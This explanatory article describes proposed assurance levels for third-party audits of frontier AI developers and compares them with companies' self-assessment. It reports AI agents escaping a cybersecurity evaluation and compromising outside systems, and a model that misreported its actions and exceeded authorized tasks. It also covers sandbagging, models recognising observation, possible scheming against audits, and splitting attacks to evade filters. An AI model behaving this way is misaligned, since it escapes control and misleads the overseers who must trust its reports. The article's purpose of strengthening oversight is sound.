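# Assurance levels for frontier AI audits, and how they compare with self-assessment

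## What an audit of a frontier AI developer is

In a frontier AI audit, a qualified outsider examines a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI systems. The auditor uses non-public information to check whether the company's statements about safety and security are true and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. According to the strongest advocates of such audits, nobody was carrying them out in full at the end of 2025. Most outside testers had the same access as ordinary users, and they examined models far more often than they examined the companies behind them.

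In a January 2026 paper, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors set out what an audit of a frontier AI developer should involve. They also proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which runs from a review of one system lasting a few weeks to continuous verification that rival governments could rely on. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser, and left in October 2024. The paper came out alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

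AVERI is a think tank and does not want to become an audit firm, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. It does plan some pilot audits, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough for 14 staff over two years. Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of the money. Staff from two of its funders, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, co-wrote the paper. The AI Underwriting Company is an insurer that writes AI standards and wants compliance with them checked, so it has an interest in audits becoming normal. The paper's 48 co-authors come from dozens of organisations and do not all endorse every claim.

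The idea of third-party AI auditing is older than AVERI. Brundage points to an earlier multi-author paper that proposed it as a way to make AI development more trustworthy, and academics and interest groups had been running ad hoc audits of algorithms for years. The 2026 paper also draws on frameworks for companies' internal audits of algorithms, proposals modelled on financial auditing, and layered schemes that combine audits of governance, model and application. When most of the paper was written, its authors learned that "AI Assurance Level" had already been used in a very different sense, and that AAL also stands for Authenticator Assurance Level.

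### Which systems and which companies

The paper counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best in existence, judged by performance on a wide range of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. The cutoff moves as the best systems improve, and it also depends on how fast they improve. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a system ten points behind is about eight months behind and in scope. If progress slows to five points a year, the same gap amounts to two years and the system falls out of scope, although the system itself has not changed. The paper acknowledges this weakness in time-based thresholds and says any rule that uses one should be easy to revise.

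Regulators more often set the threshold by computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to administer. These proxies become outdated. Early rules looked at the computing power a developer used for pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning (a different kind of training) and the computing power a model uses while it answers have since grown in importance, and a measure of pre-training misses both. A threshold based on general capability can also miss a system trained on specialised data, which may be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general tests. The paper leaves such systems outside its definition but does not say they should be exempt from audits. It also concentrates on closed-weight models, those whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) the company does not release.

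The distinction between a model and a system matters because a system may be dangerous even when the model alone is not. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), an earlier framework from the London evaluation organisation Apollo Research, treats a system as the model together with such things as its standing instructions and the databases it can search. In its example, a model has no offensive hacking ability of its own, but the system may be dangerous if the standing instructions include the documentation for hacking software.

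A developer, in the paper's sense, is a company that trains a frontier model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, through further training or major new features such as tool use. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model is not a developer, regardless of its size. Hosting a service where customers fine-tune existing models (train them further for their own purposes) does not by itself make a company a developer either.

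The auditor examines the developer as a whole, because an accurate audit of the flagship chatbot alone could still leave out the company's riskiest system. Such companies hold many models at once, including research versions, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They also store weights that a thief could run without any of the public product's safeguards.

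### One claim, four activities

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which is a report on the model's properties, tests and risks. It might include a claim such as "this model cannot reliably help with novel cyberattacks."

An **evaluation** measures something, such as how well a model can hack. The evaluator gives the model hacking tasks, counts the ones it completes and notes where it fails. These tests would make sense even if the company had claimed nothing. An evaluation can also examine an organisation, for instance how a company decides that a model is ready for release.

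**Verification** checks whether the sentence is true. The verifier has to settle what "reliably" and "novel" mean and which version of the model "this" refers to. They might rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for results that the company left out, and check that customers now use the version that was tested. Verification can fail even after a good evaluation result, for example, if the model did badly on the hacking tasks but the company then released a later version with better tools.

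**Assessment** is the general word for either activity or both. The term is broad enough to include an academic's criticism of the cyber section of a published system card. Assessment by the company itself, including by its internal audit staff, is self-assessment.

**An audit** is an assessment that a qualified party carries out systematically and from evidence, to assure other people that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. For frontier AI, the 2026 paper adds that the party must come from outside the company and have deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor given the cyberattack sentence would test the model and verify the claim, then check whether the company's own policy required these tests before release, who read the results, and whether that person could have stopped the launch.

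Those last questions are included because verification alone would reward vagueness. If a company says only that it thought about safety before release, the claim is probably true and easy to confirm, but almost worthless. The paper therefore recommends that auditors hold companies to their own policies, the law and good industry practice, including informal practice, as well as to their claims.

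Other writers use "audit" more loosely. Sharkey and colleagues include evaluations because a compliance audit needs settled standards, which much of AI safety does not yet have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as structured evaluations that show how well models and methods meet specific criteria. Much of what earlier literature calls an AI audit would be a third-party evaluation in the 2026 vocabulary.

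### The company, the assessor and the people who rely on the result

The standard accounting description of this kind of work has three parties. It comes from ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance engagements. *Three party relationship*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains the roles. The responsible party runs the operations or supplies the information, and answers for the subject matter. The practitioner examines that subject matter. The users receive the responsible party's services, assets or information and want assurance about them.

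For frontier AI, the responsible party is the developer and the practitioner is the auditor. The users Kahn lists are businesses that buy AI models, insurers deciding whether to write a policy, and investors who could lose money if a hidden risk came to light. Regulators are also users, as is the public, which bears some of the risk without having bought anything. These users do not all need the same information. A hospital buying a model needs to know about the version it will run, while a government may care more about a system that the developer uses only internally.

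Self-assessment merges two of the three roles, since the company that makes the cyberattack claim also decides whether the evidence supports it. Using an outside assessor separates them again, though less completely than the diagram suggests. Assessment organisations get their money from both philanthropy and the developers themselves, so the practitioner may depend on the responsible party for funding and future access. The users may also see less than the company does, because the paper allows for a full report to the board and executives and a redacted or summarised one for everybody else.

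### Confidence in a finding is not a grade for safety

A level of assurance describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. Accountants already distinguish limited from reasonable assurance in this sense, and the AI Assurance Levels extend the idea.

Two imaginary audits of the cyberattack claim show how an audit's level of assurance differs from its findings. One auditor spends three weeks querying a model from outside the company and finds no sign that it can help with novel attacks. Another spends two years inside a different company, with access to everything, and concludes that its model can help with such attacks and that its safeguards barely slow an attacker down. The second audit has the higher level of assurance but the less favorable findings, so a buyer who compared the companies by level alone would choose the one with a model known to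 help attackers.

The paper says that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that safeguards are very poor, but nearly all its sample conclusions are favourable. It also says that the auditor and company will work together, and that the company may fix problems the auditor finds before anything is published. If audits follow that pattern in practice, most published reports will be favourable, and readers may come to treat a high assurance level as a sign of safety.

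The paper also defines the assurance level in two slightly different ways. The main text ties it to how confident the auditor is, while the glossary ties it to how confident a sceptical third party can be, given the auditor's access, evidence and methods. These can differ because an auditor may have excellent reasons for a conclusion but be unable to show them to anyone. The glossary's definition is more useful to a user outside the company.

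### What the assessor can see

Confidence in an audit's findings depends heavily on what the auditor can access. To describe kinds of access, Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built and deployed a system.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What this makes possible for the cyberattack claim |
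|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Set hacking tasks; try to get past refusals |
| Gray-box | Some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each word or the model's intermediate reasoning | Use those probabilities to guide attacks; look for abilities that the final answers hide |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and architecture | Fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant ability appears; study its internal mechanisms |
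| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, deployment details, results of internal tests | See how the company ran its own tests; check whether the test tasks were in the training data |

Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box. An auditor could read every internal document but only be able to use the model through a chat interface, or have the weights but know nothing about how the company trained the model. The 2026 paper doesn't define outside-the-box access in its glossary, although Casper is one of its authors and much of what the paper says auditors should see, such as decision logs and internal risk assessments, is information of this kind.

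Different works also define the types of access differently, and the disagreement is most awkward for training data. The 2026 glossary puts it under white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it under outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes weights, source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but typically not the data. If an audit report describes the access only as "white-box", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditor saw the training data. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing its access and methods, and this inconsistency supports their argument.

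An assessor with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, which limits what they can learn. If the model refuses every request for attack code, the assessor cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or a separate filter is catching the requests. Only in the second case would the danger return if someone removed the filter. Casper and colleagues make this point about components in general. They add that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the result depends on which ones the assessor thought of, and that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases.

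*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system in question and because anyone can query an AI system repeatedly. It also holds that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems right for the inputs the assessor tried, in the configuration the assessor had. Casper and colleagues are worried about other inputs and configurations, so the two positions are mostly compatible. The paper also offers a way to rank kinds of access by how close they bring an auditor, resources aside, to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

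Developers hesitate to give auditors full access because an auditor who could rebuild the system could also leak it. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. For the cyberattack claim, this would be nearly as good as having the weights, because the auditor could fine-tune the model, study its internals and use them to attack it.

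## What a company's own safety assessment can and cannot show

A developer's staff already have the access that an outside auditor must negotiate for. They can fine-tune the model, inspect its training data, ask a colleague how a filter works, and quickly rerun a test if the result looks odd. Much of what the public knows about frontier AI safety comes from their work, and an auditor would spend a good part of any audit checking it.

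### From in-house tests to a system card

Self-assessment starts with evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer that finds its system is very capable at hacking or biology may make it decline such tasks for the general public. If the system lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The developer may test and fix the system several times before deciding to launch it.

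Developers usually make that decision under a safety framework they wrote themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the assurance levels, compared the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the four kinds of risk it proposes that audits cover. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. According to the paper, many frameworks also set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk, and many claims about safeguards are vague. A company can therefore follow its framework and still leave a serious risk unexamined.

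The system card includes some of what the company found but often gives little detail about how the company reached its results. Brundage and colleagues add that some cards refer to outside testers without naming them. Readers usually can't tell whether a company softened a bad result or left it out.

Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue at length about a particular danger. Anthropic wrote one in 2025 about the risk of sabotage by its Claude models and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review it. This outside review still relied partly on the company's word. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), METR based its conclusions mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions, and much less on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

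### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors check whether their own company's safeguards work and whether colleagues follow its procedures. They report directly to the board, so an executive who dislikes a finding has less power to suppress it. Internal audit dates back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

Gomez and colleagues think frontier developers could use internal audit to fill a gap. Developers already commission outside tests of particular models and obtain ordinary security certificates, but there is little evidence that anyone provides assurance about governance across a whole company, or about whether a company complies with its own safety framework. Current external checks also largely exclude models that staff use before release. Internal auditors could examine all of this without moving sensitive data to another organisation,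 and they would still be there a year later to check whether the company had made a promised fix.

The authors divide the work into three layers:

| Layer | A question for the internal auditor | How fast the answer goes out of date | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do? | Quickly, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards | Whether a thief could take the weights |
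| Surrounding systems | Would monitoring catch an abuse, and could staff contain it? | More slowly | How often the model's own safeguards fail |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work at all |

Good governance on paper is not enough. Before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor who looked only at the policies could have given the company a good report.

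Timing is a problem for internal audit too. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major frontier model releases at roughly 110 days, so three new models could come out between audits. Threats also change in that time. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model, and by November it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the work. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks but give only limited assurance, and continuous automated checks for companies that can afford them.

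### Why internal audit does not count as independent

Brundage and colleagues discuss internal audit in a footnote. They accept that internal audit teams have some operational independence from the people who build products, and that companies may describe them as independent. But these teams alone do not meet the paper's threshold for credible assurance.

The footnote barely explains why, but the rest of the paper gives a reason. An internal auditor works for the company whose claims are in question. Reporting to the board protects the auditor from pressure by product managers who want to move quickly, but the board also has an interest in the product's success. Frontier AI expertise is also scarce, so a company may recruit auditors from its own safety team, and they could then review controls they recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period in such cases.

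The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may not trust a purely in-house team to assess its own company. They prefer a mixed arrangement, in which the company's chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides who may see the most sensitive material. The words "on their own" in the footnote are compatible with this arrangement.

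A company can also contract out its whole internal audit function, which makes the boundary harder to draw. The auditors then work for another firm, but the developer has chosen and paid them. Much the same could be true of an auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2, since only the higher levels rule out payment by the company under audit. The remaining difference is that an internal auditor, outsourced or not, answers to the board, while an auditor in the 2026 sense has to give people outside the company grounds for confidence. If a developer let its outsourced internal auditors choose their own methods and publish what they found, I doubt they would differ much from auditors in the 2026 sense.

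### What insiders can see that outsiders cannot

Outside testers often work in a rush. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, had agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Brundage and colleagues describe testers who have a fraction of a developer's computing budget, staff and tools, and who face tight limits on how often they can query a model. These testers also sometimes find that the model has changed partway through a test. An in-house team can wait for a bug to be fixed or ask colleagues about it.

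Some questions are almost impossible to answer from outside the company. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI has been reviewing its newer models' behavior during testing and has warned that it may find more incidents. That review depends on internal records, which outsiders with only chat access do not have.

Full access does not make the tests reliable. Both the companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation cannot yet ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is very hard to get results that are informative beyond the specific settings tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them, which makes it harder to learn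 how they behave at other times. Insiders face this problem too, but they can compare a model's test results with records of its ordinary work.

### Limits of knowledge

Brundage and colleagues identify two basic weaknesses of self-assessment. The first is that people who build a model know a great deal about how they trained it but may know much less about how a hospital or a criminal gang will use it. The second is the risk of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and help each other explain away warnings, until they find failure hard to imagine, or at least to mention.

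Their evidence for groupthink comes from organisational psychology in general, and they cite no study of it inside an AI developer. They have more direct evidence that outsiders notice problems. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This shows the value of extra expertise and a fresh look, but not whether the developers' own staff had missed the problems because of groupthink, lack of time or ignorance.

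Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are a clearer example of a mistaken assumption. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In a separate incident, an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. The people running these exercises presumably expected the barriers to hold. A team that checks a barrier using the assumptions it made when building it can easily miss the same gap twice, and adding colleagues who share those assumptions may not help.

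### Commercial pressure

The other weakness is that the company judging whether a model is too risky also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They point to a senior OpenAI researcher who resigned in 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. One resignation doesn't show how common the problem is, but every developer that competes on speed has the same incentive. The paper's main cautionary example from another industry is Boeing, whose employees felt similar pressure when they certified their own company's aircraft.

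This pressure can affect a result without anyone lying. The developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, when to stop, and what counts as a pass. If each choice leans slightly towards release, the system card can be accurate in every sentence and still give too favourable a picture.

Commercial pressure and lack of knowledge also need different remedies. A developer can hire a biologist to fill a gap in its expertise, but the biologist will then depend on the developer for a salary. An auditor with no financial ties to the company may still miss a danger that a biologist would have spotted. An outsider solves both problems only if they are independent and know the subject.

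Self-assessment can work tolerably well when false claims have consequences. Under the European Union's CE marking system, manufacturers of many products may themselves declare that the products meet safety rules. They must test against common standards, keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility if a product proves unsafe. Authorities carry out spot checks and can order recalls. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design. Brundage and colleagues include this system among their lessons from other industries. Frontier AI does not yet have auditing criteria detailed and widely accepted enough to support the same arrangement.

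### The model OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. In some internal tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

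A day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because its own staff had looked for a problem and found one. As far as the public accounts show, no outside auditor forced the decision. This counts against the simplest criticism of self-assessment, that companies will always find a way to pass their own products.

Those accounts rely almost entirely on OpenAI, particularly on what Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal notes that the coverage did not identify them. Without knowing the tests, the scores or the pass mark, an outsider cannot judge whether the model fell just short or failed badly. The comparison also does not show whether the previous model was safe enough.

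GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less likely to stop early, according to Digital Trends. Jain said it was hard to balance that persistence against the need to keep an agent within its permitted scope. An auditor could rerun the tests and confirm the numbers. But the decision also required a judgment about how much overstepping people should tolerate in return for a more useful agent, and OpenAI made that judgment alone.

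It is also hard to know how far this case generalises. After a summer of incidents, releasing a model that oversteps its instructions could have hurt OpenAI's business, so the company may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. If a company wrongly passes a model in a year with fewer incidents, there may be no announcement to examine. Rai reports that Jain told the *Journal* OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but this leaves open what bar applies to models it keeps internal. OpenAI is still refining the underlying model.

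### Two meanings of "baseline"

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum level of outside scrutiny for every frontier AI developer. They want the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon.

Self-assessment is a baseline in the sense that other assessments are compared with it. The authors defend short outside reviews as a place to start because such reviews add evidence to what a company says about itself.

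AAL-1 sets the same minimum for every audit, but companies' own safety assessments vary in thoroughness. Suppose the same outside team spends three weeks at each of two developers. One has a large safety staff and publishes its methods in detail, and the other has run a handful of standard tests. Both audits could qualify as AAL-1, but the team will probably find more that is new at the second company. At the first, its main contribution may be to give outsiders a reason to believe results that were already sound.

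The scale has no level zero, though it seems to imply that self-assessment belongs there. This can mislead, because self-assessment is not simply a weaker audit. A developer's staff may have deeper access than an auditor at AAL-2 and be justifiably confident in their conclusions, but they still have trouble convincing a sceptic. Self-assessment therefore belongs below AAL-1 under the glossary's definition of assurance, which concerns the confidence of a sceptical third party. It could rank well above AAL-1 if the scale measured only how much the assessor knows.

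### Other things to compare an audit with

Public transparency, which Brundage and colleagues call a baseline that auditing builds on, is one alternative. Publication lets any critic check a claim, including critics the company would never have hired. But a company cannot publish everything, because details of a safeguard may help someone defeat it. Much of the material also needs expert interpretation. Public transparency partly overlaps with self-assessment, because a system card is a company's own assessment made public. An audit will look more informative when compared with the card than when compared with everything the company knows.

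Government testing is a more demanding comparison for private audits than self-assessment is, because it already involves outsiders. The authors doubt that governments can recruit enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they do not want a single institution to control AI oversight. They therefore favour private auditors under public supervision. Yet some of their best examples of outsiders finding problems come from the British and American government institutes. Where those institutes have already tested a model, a private auditor who runs similar tests adds less, and might do more good by examining how the company makes decisions. The authors also cite polling in which Americans prefer independent experts to both self-assessment and direct government testing, but this is evidence of whom people trust and offers little evidence of who finds more faults.

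AAL-1 looks weakest when compared with the standard for a full audit. Financial auditors must reach a level of confidence called reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues place its equivalent at AAL-2. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. A developer that announces an "independent audit" after a three-week review at AAL-1 may have more evidence for its claims than before, but a buyer used to audited accounts will probably assume that the auditor did much more.

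## The AI Assurance Levels and what the first two cover

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much of what a company says the auditor accepts without checking. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of it, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything the company does. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can, and looks for conclusions that would hold even if it does.

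Suppose a developer's head of security signs a letter saying that only 30 employees can copy the model's weights. Auditors call this a written representation, a formal statement by company staff that certain facts are true. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the letter and say in the report that the finding depends on it. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to ask for a sample of access records and talk to the people who grant access. The auditor could still use the letter to decide what to check, but the conclusion would no longer depend on it.

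### What rises from level to level

Checking more statements takes more time, deeper access and a wider range of skills. It also makes the auditor's independence more important, because readers then rely more on the auditor's judgment than on the company's word. The table summarises the four levels as Brundage and colleagues describe them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Typical work | Who audits | Still taken on trust |
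|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system; a little internal information about it | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; a few interviews | One organisation or small team, with standard conflict-of-interest disclosures | Most company statements |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; safety cases, logs and decision records | Rerun some company tests; check the deployed model; interview staff across departments | Accredited organisation, often with subcontractors, under stricter independence rules | That samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
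| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Several accredited auditors under an oversight body, with no payment from the company | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Full access to systems, hardware and sites | Verification designed to catch deliberate deception | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography |

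Readers can't tell an audit's level from its duration or type of access alone. A three-month audit could be at AAL-1 or AAL-2, depending on what the auditor did in that time. The paper describes AAL-1 access as black-box, but that access includes the model's intermediate reasoning and the raw scores behind each word, which are gray-box under the paper's own glossary.

Scope also widens, from one system at AAL-1 towards the whole company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope at AAL-2 and above as the most expansive its authors know of in the literature. Auditors at these levels examine models and their safeguards, computing hardware, and governance. They check hardware because unaccounted-for computing power may have been used for an unannounced model. Examining governance helps them judge the other evidence, since a risk assessment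 deserves less trust if its writer needed a favourable answer to keep a launch on schedule.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year if people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets during an audit.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An audit can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about a whole company or system drawn from a correct finding about one part. Frontier developers are especially easy to misjudge because much of their work is secret and changes quickly, and auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. The paper describes four versions of the error.

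Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot has strong safeguards against misuse. But the company's riskiest product might be a customised model it supplied to a government agency, which runs it in its own data centre with fewer restrictions. The auditor would have learned little about that model.

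Other findings are accurate on the day of the test but not a week later. The paper calls this configuration drift. The model's weights may stay the same while engineers give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some requests to a different model. They may make the change only for certain users or at certain times of day. Evaluators also report that providers sometimes swap in weaker or compressed models without notice when their servers are busy. An auditor who doesn't check for this may test a different model from the one named in the report.

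Safe parts can also add up to an unsafe whole. An attacker could split a hacking project into a dozen ordinary-looking programming questions and ask them from several accounts. Each answer might be harmless on its own, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time would find nothing wrong, but the attacker could still end up with a working tool. Researchers have shown that this works, and people have since done it in practice. Assessing parts separately can also make a company look more dangerous than it is. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, which an auditor who tested only the model would miss.

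The fourth error is to mistake good product security for good company security. A developer may protect its public service with login checks, request limits and monitoring for abuse but leave its stored weights or research code poorly guarded. Those safeguards don't help once someone has stolen the weights. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of AI research secrets from OpenAI and Google, and think there have probably been others the public doesn't know about.

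An auditor with deep access can still make this error if they use that access elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It starts with the risks from developers' internal use of AI and lists protecting model weights among the areas evaluators should add. An embedded evaluator could therefore know in detail how a company monitors its AI agents but know little about whether someone could steal the model.

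### Error and fraud

Auditors distinguish between error, which is unintentional misstatement, and fraud, which is deliberate deception. Suppose a system card says that the company ran its hacking tests on the version it released, but the results come from an older version. An engineer may have selected the wrong version by accident, or a manager may have known that the final version did worse and kept the old results, and the system card would look the same either way.

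Fraud is harder to detect than an accidental mistake because the person responsible can react to the audit. A mistake usually leaves traces, and staff will answer questions about it honestly. A manager who wants to hide a bad result can delete a log, tell staff what to say, or steer the auditor towards other tests. Reading the company's records more carefully may not help if the company chose which records to hand over.

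The auditor then needs to know that nothing important is missing. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and it is very hard to solve. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the files left behind might look normal.

According to the paper, audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find some errors but are less likely to find fraud, and the two higher levels are meant to address deception. The division is less clear in practice, because AAL-2 auditors should be able to catch a company that publishes its good results and leaves out the bad ones, and such omissions are often deliberate. An auditor who reruns tests and reads logs may detect a clumsy deception but can miss one that the company plans carefully over a long period.

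A model may also mislead an auditor even when everyone at the company is honest. Models can perform below their ability on a test, which is called sandbagging, and AAL-2 auditors are supposed to look for it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Nine months have passed, so auditors can no longer assume that AI systems lack this ability.

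### AAL-1: a few weeks with one system

An AAL-1 auditor studies one system, mainly through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model). The company provides several versions and settings of the system and lets the auditor switch off the safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block certain requests and answers. The auditor also gets a written overview of the safeguards, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, and signed statements on matters such as how the company trained the model.

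The auditor then runs tests that the company has not seen, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and manipulation. Next, the auditor does limited red-teaming, trying to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. The auditor also reads the company's documents and interviews a few key people about how the company governs safety and who reports to whom.

Switching off the classifiers shows the auditor whether they caused a refusal. However, developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training still works when the classifiers are off. Some developers keep "helpful-only" versions with most of these refusals removed. Without such a version, an AAL-1 auditor may conclude that a model can't do a task when it has only been trained to refuse it.

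At this level, auditors can find abilities that show up in standard tests, such as writing working exploit code, and safeguards that fail easily. They may also notice obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its other documents. They are unlikely to find abilities that only a skilled and patient tester could draw out, or to learn that staff ignore a written procedure. They will not see systems the company does not mention or anything it deliberately hides.

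One evaluation organisation or a small team can do all of this. They make the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures, but the independence rules are less strict than at higher levels.

The sample conclusion in the paper reflects these limits. The imaginary auditors say they tested the system through an API for three weeks and found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." Quoting the finding without the time and access limits would make it sound much stronger. Three weeks without a finding means more if the tests were hard and the testers were good at hacking, so a useful report would also describe what kinds of ability the tests could have detected.

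The auditor may comment on how the company works, but only as it applies to the audited system. Staff who followed the release procedure for a chatbot may not follow it for an internal coding agent. The exception is a company that does almost nothing besides developing the audited system.

AAL-1 can rule out only a few of the abstraction errors. The paper gives the example of confusing a model with the system built around it, which the auditor can avoid by testing both. The company may still have a riskier product elsewhere, change its settings the next day, or store its weights badly.

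### AAL-2: months inside the company

An AAL-2 auditor spends months on the work and sees much more of the company. They have gray-box access to its key systems and can remove all safeguards to examine the model, which largely solves the problem of refusals. They also get samples of the training and testing logs, parts of the training data, and records of how the company allocated its computing power. On the governance side, they can read about past incidents and see records of important decisions.

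The company also hands over its unredacted safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the company might argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a certain ability, or because a filter catches nearly all attempts to use that ability. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to verify most or all aspects of these arguments. That will be difficult where an argument depends on a complete record, such as a list of every training run, because the auditor has only samples.

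The auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal evaluations to check whether staff carried them out as described. They also attack the safeguards more thoroughly than at AAL-1 and use their access to the model's inner workings to look for sandbagging.

AAL-2 auditors then check whether customers are using the model they audited. One method is to take a statistical signature of the audited model and see if the deployed one matches it. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish the limits of this technique. It may reveal a large change in the weights, but researchers have done little work on whether similar methods could detect a new system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or a different filter. An AAL-2 auditor can therefore rule out some configuration drift but may miss a small change in settings.

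Interviews help the auditor compare policy with practice. For example, a release checklist may list the security review as complete, while the security team remembers having only an afternoon to do it. The auditor speaks to staff in safety, security, policy and product, who may remember the same decision differently, and reads the escalation log to see what happened when somebody objected. An AAL-1 auditor, with a few interviews and the company's own documents, would probably learn only that the review was marked complete.

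With this evidence, an auditor can find carelessness, basic security failures, selective reporting of test results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas examined. The auditor may miss secret training runs, systems that the company keeps off its own lists, and problems in systems or processes outside the samples.

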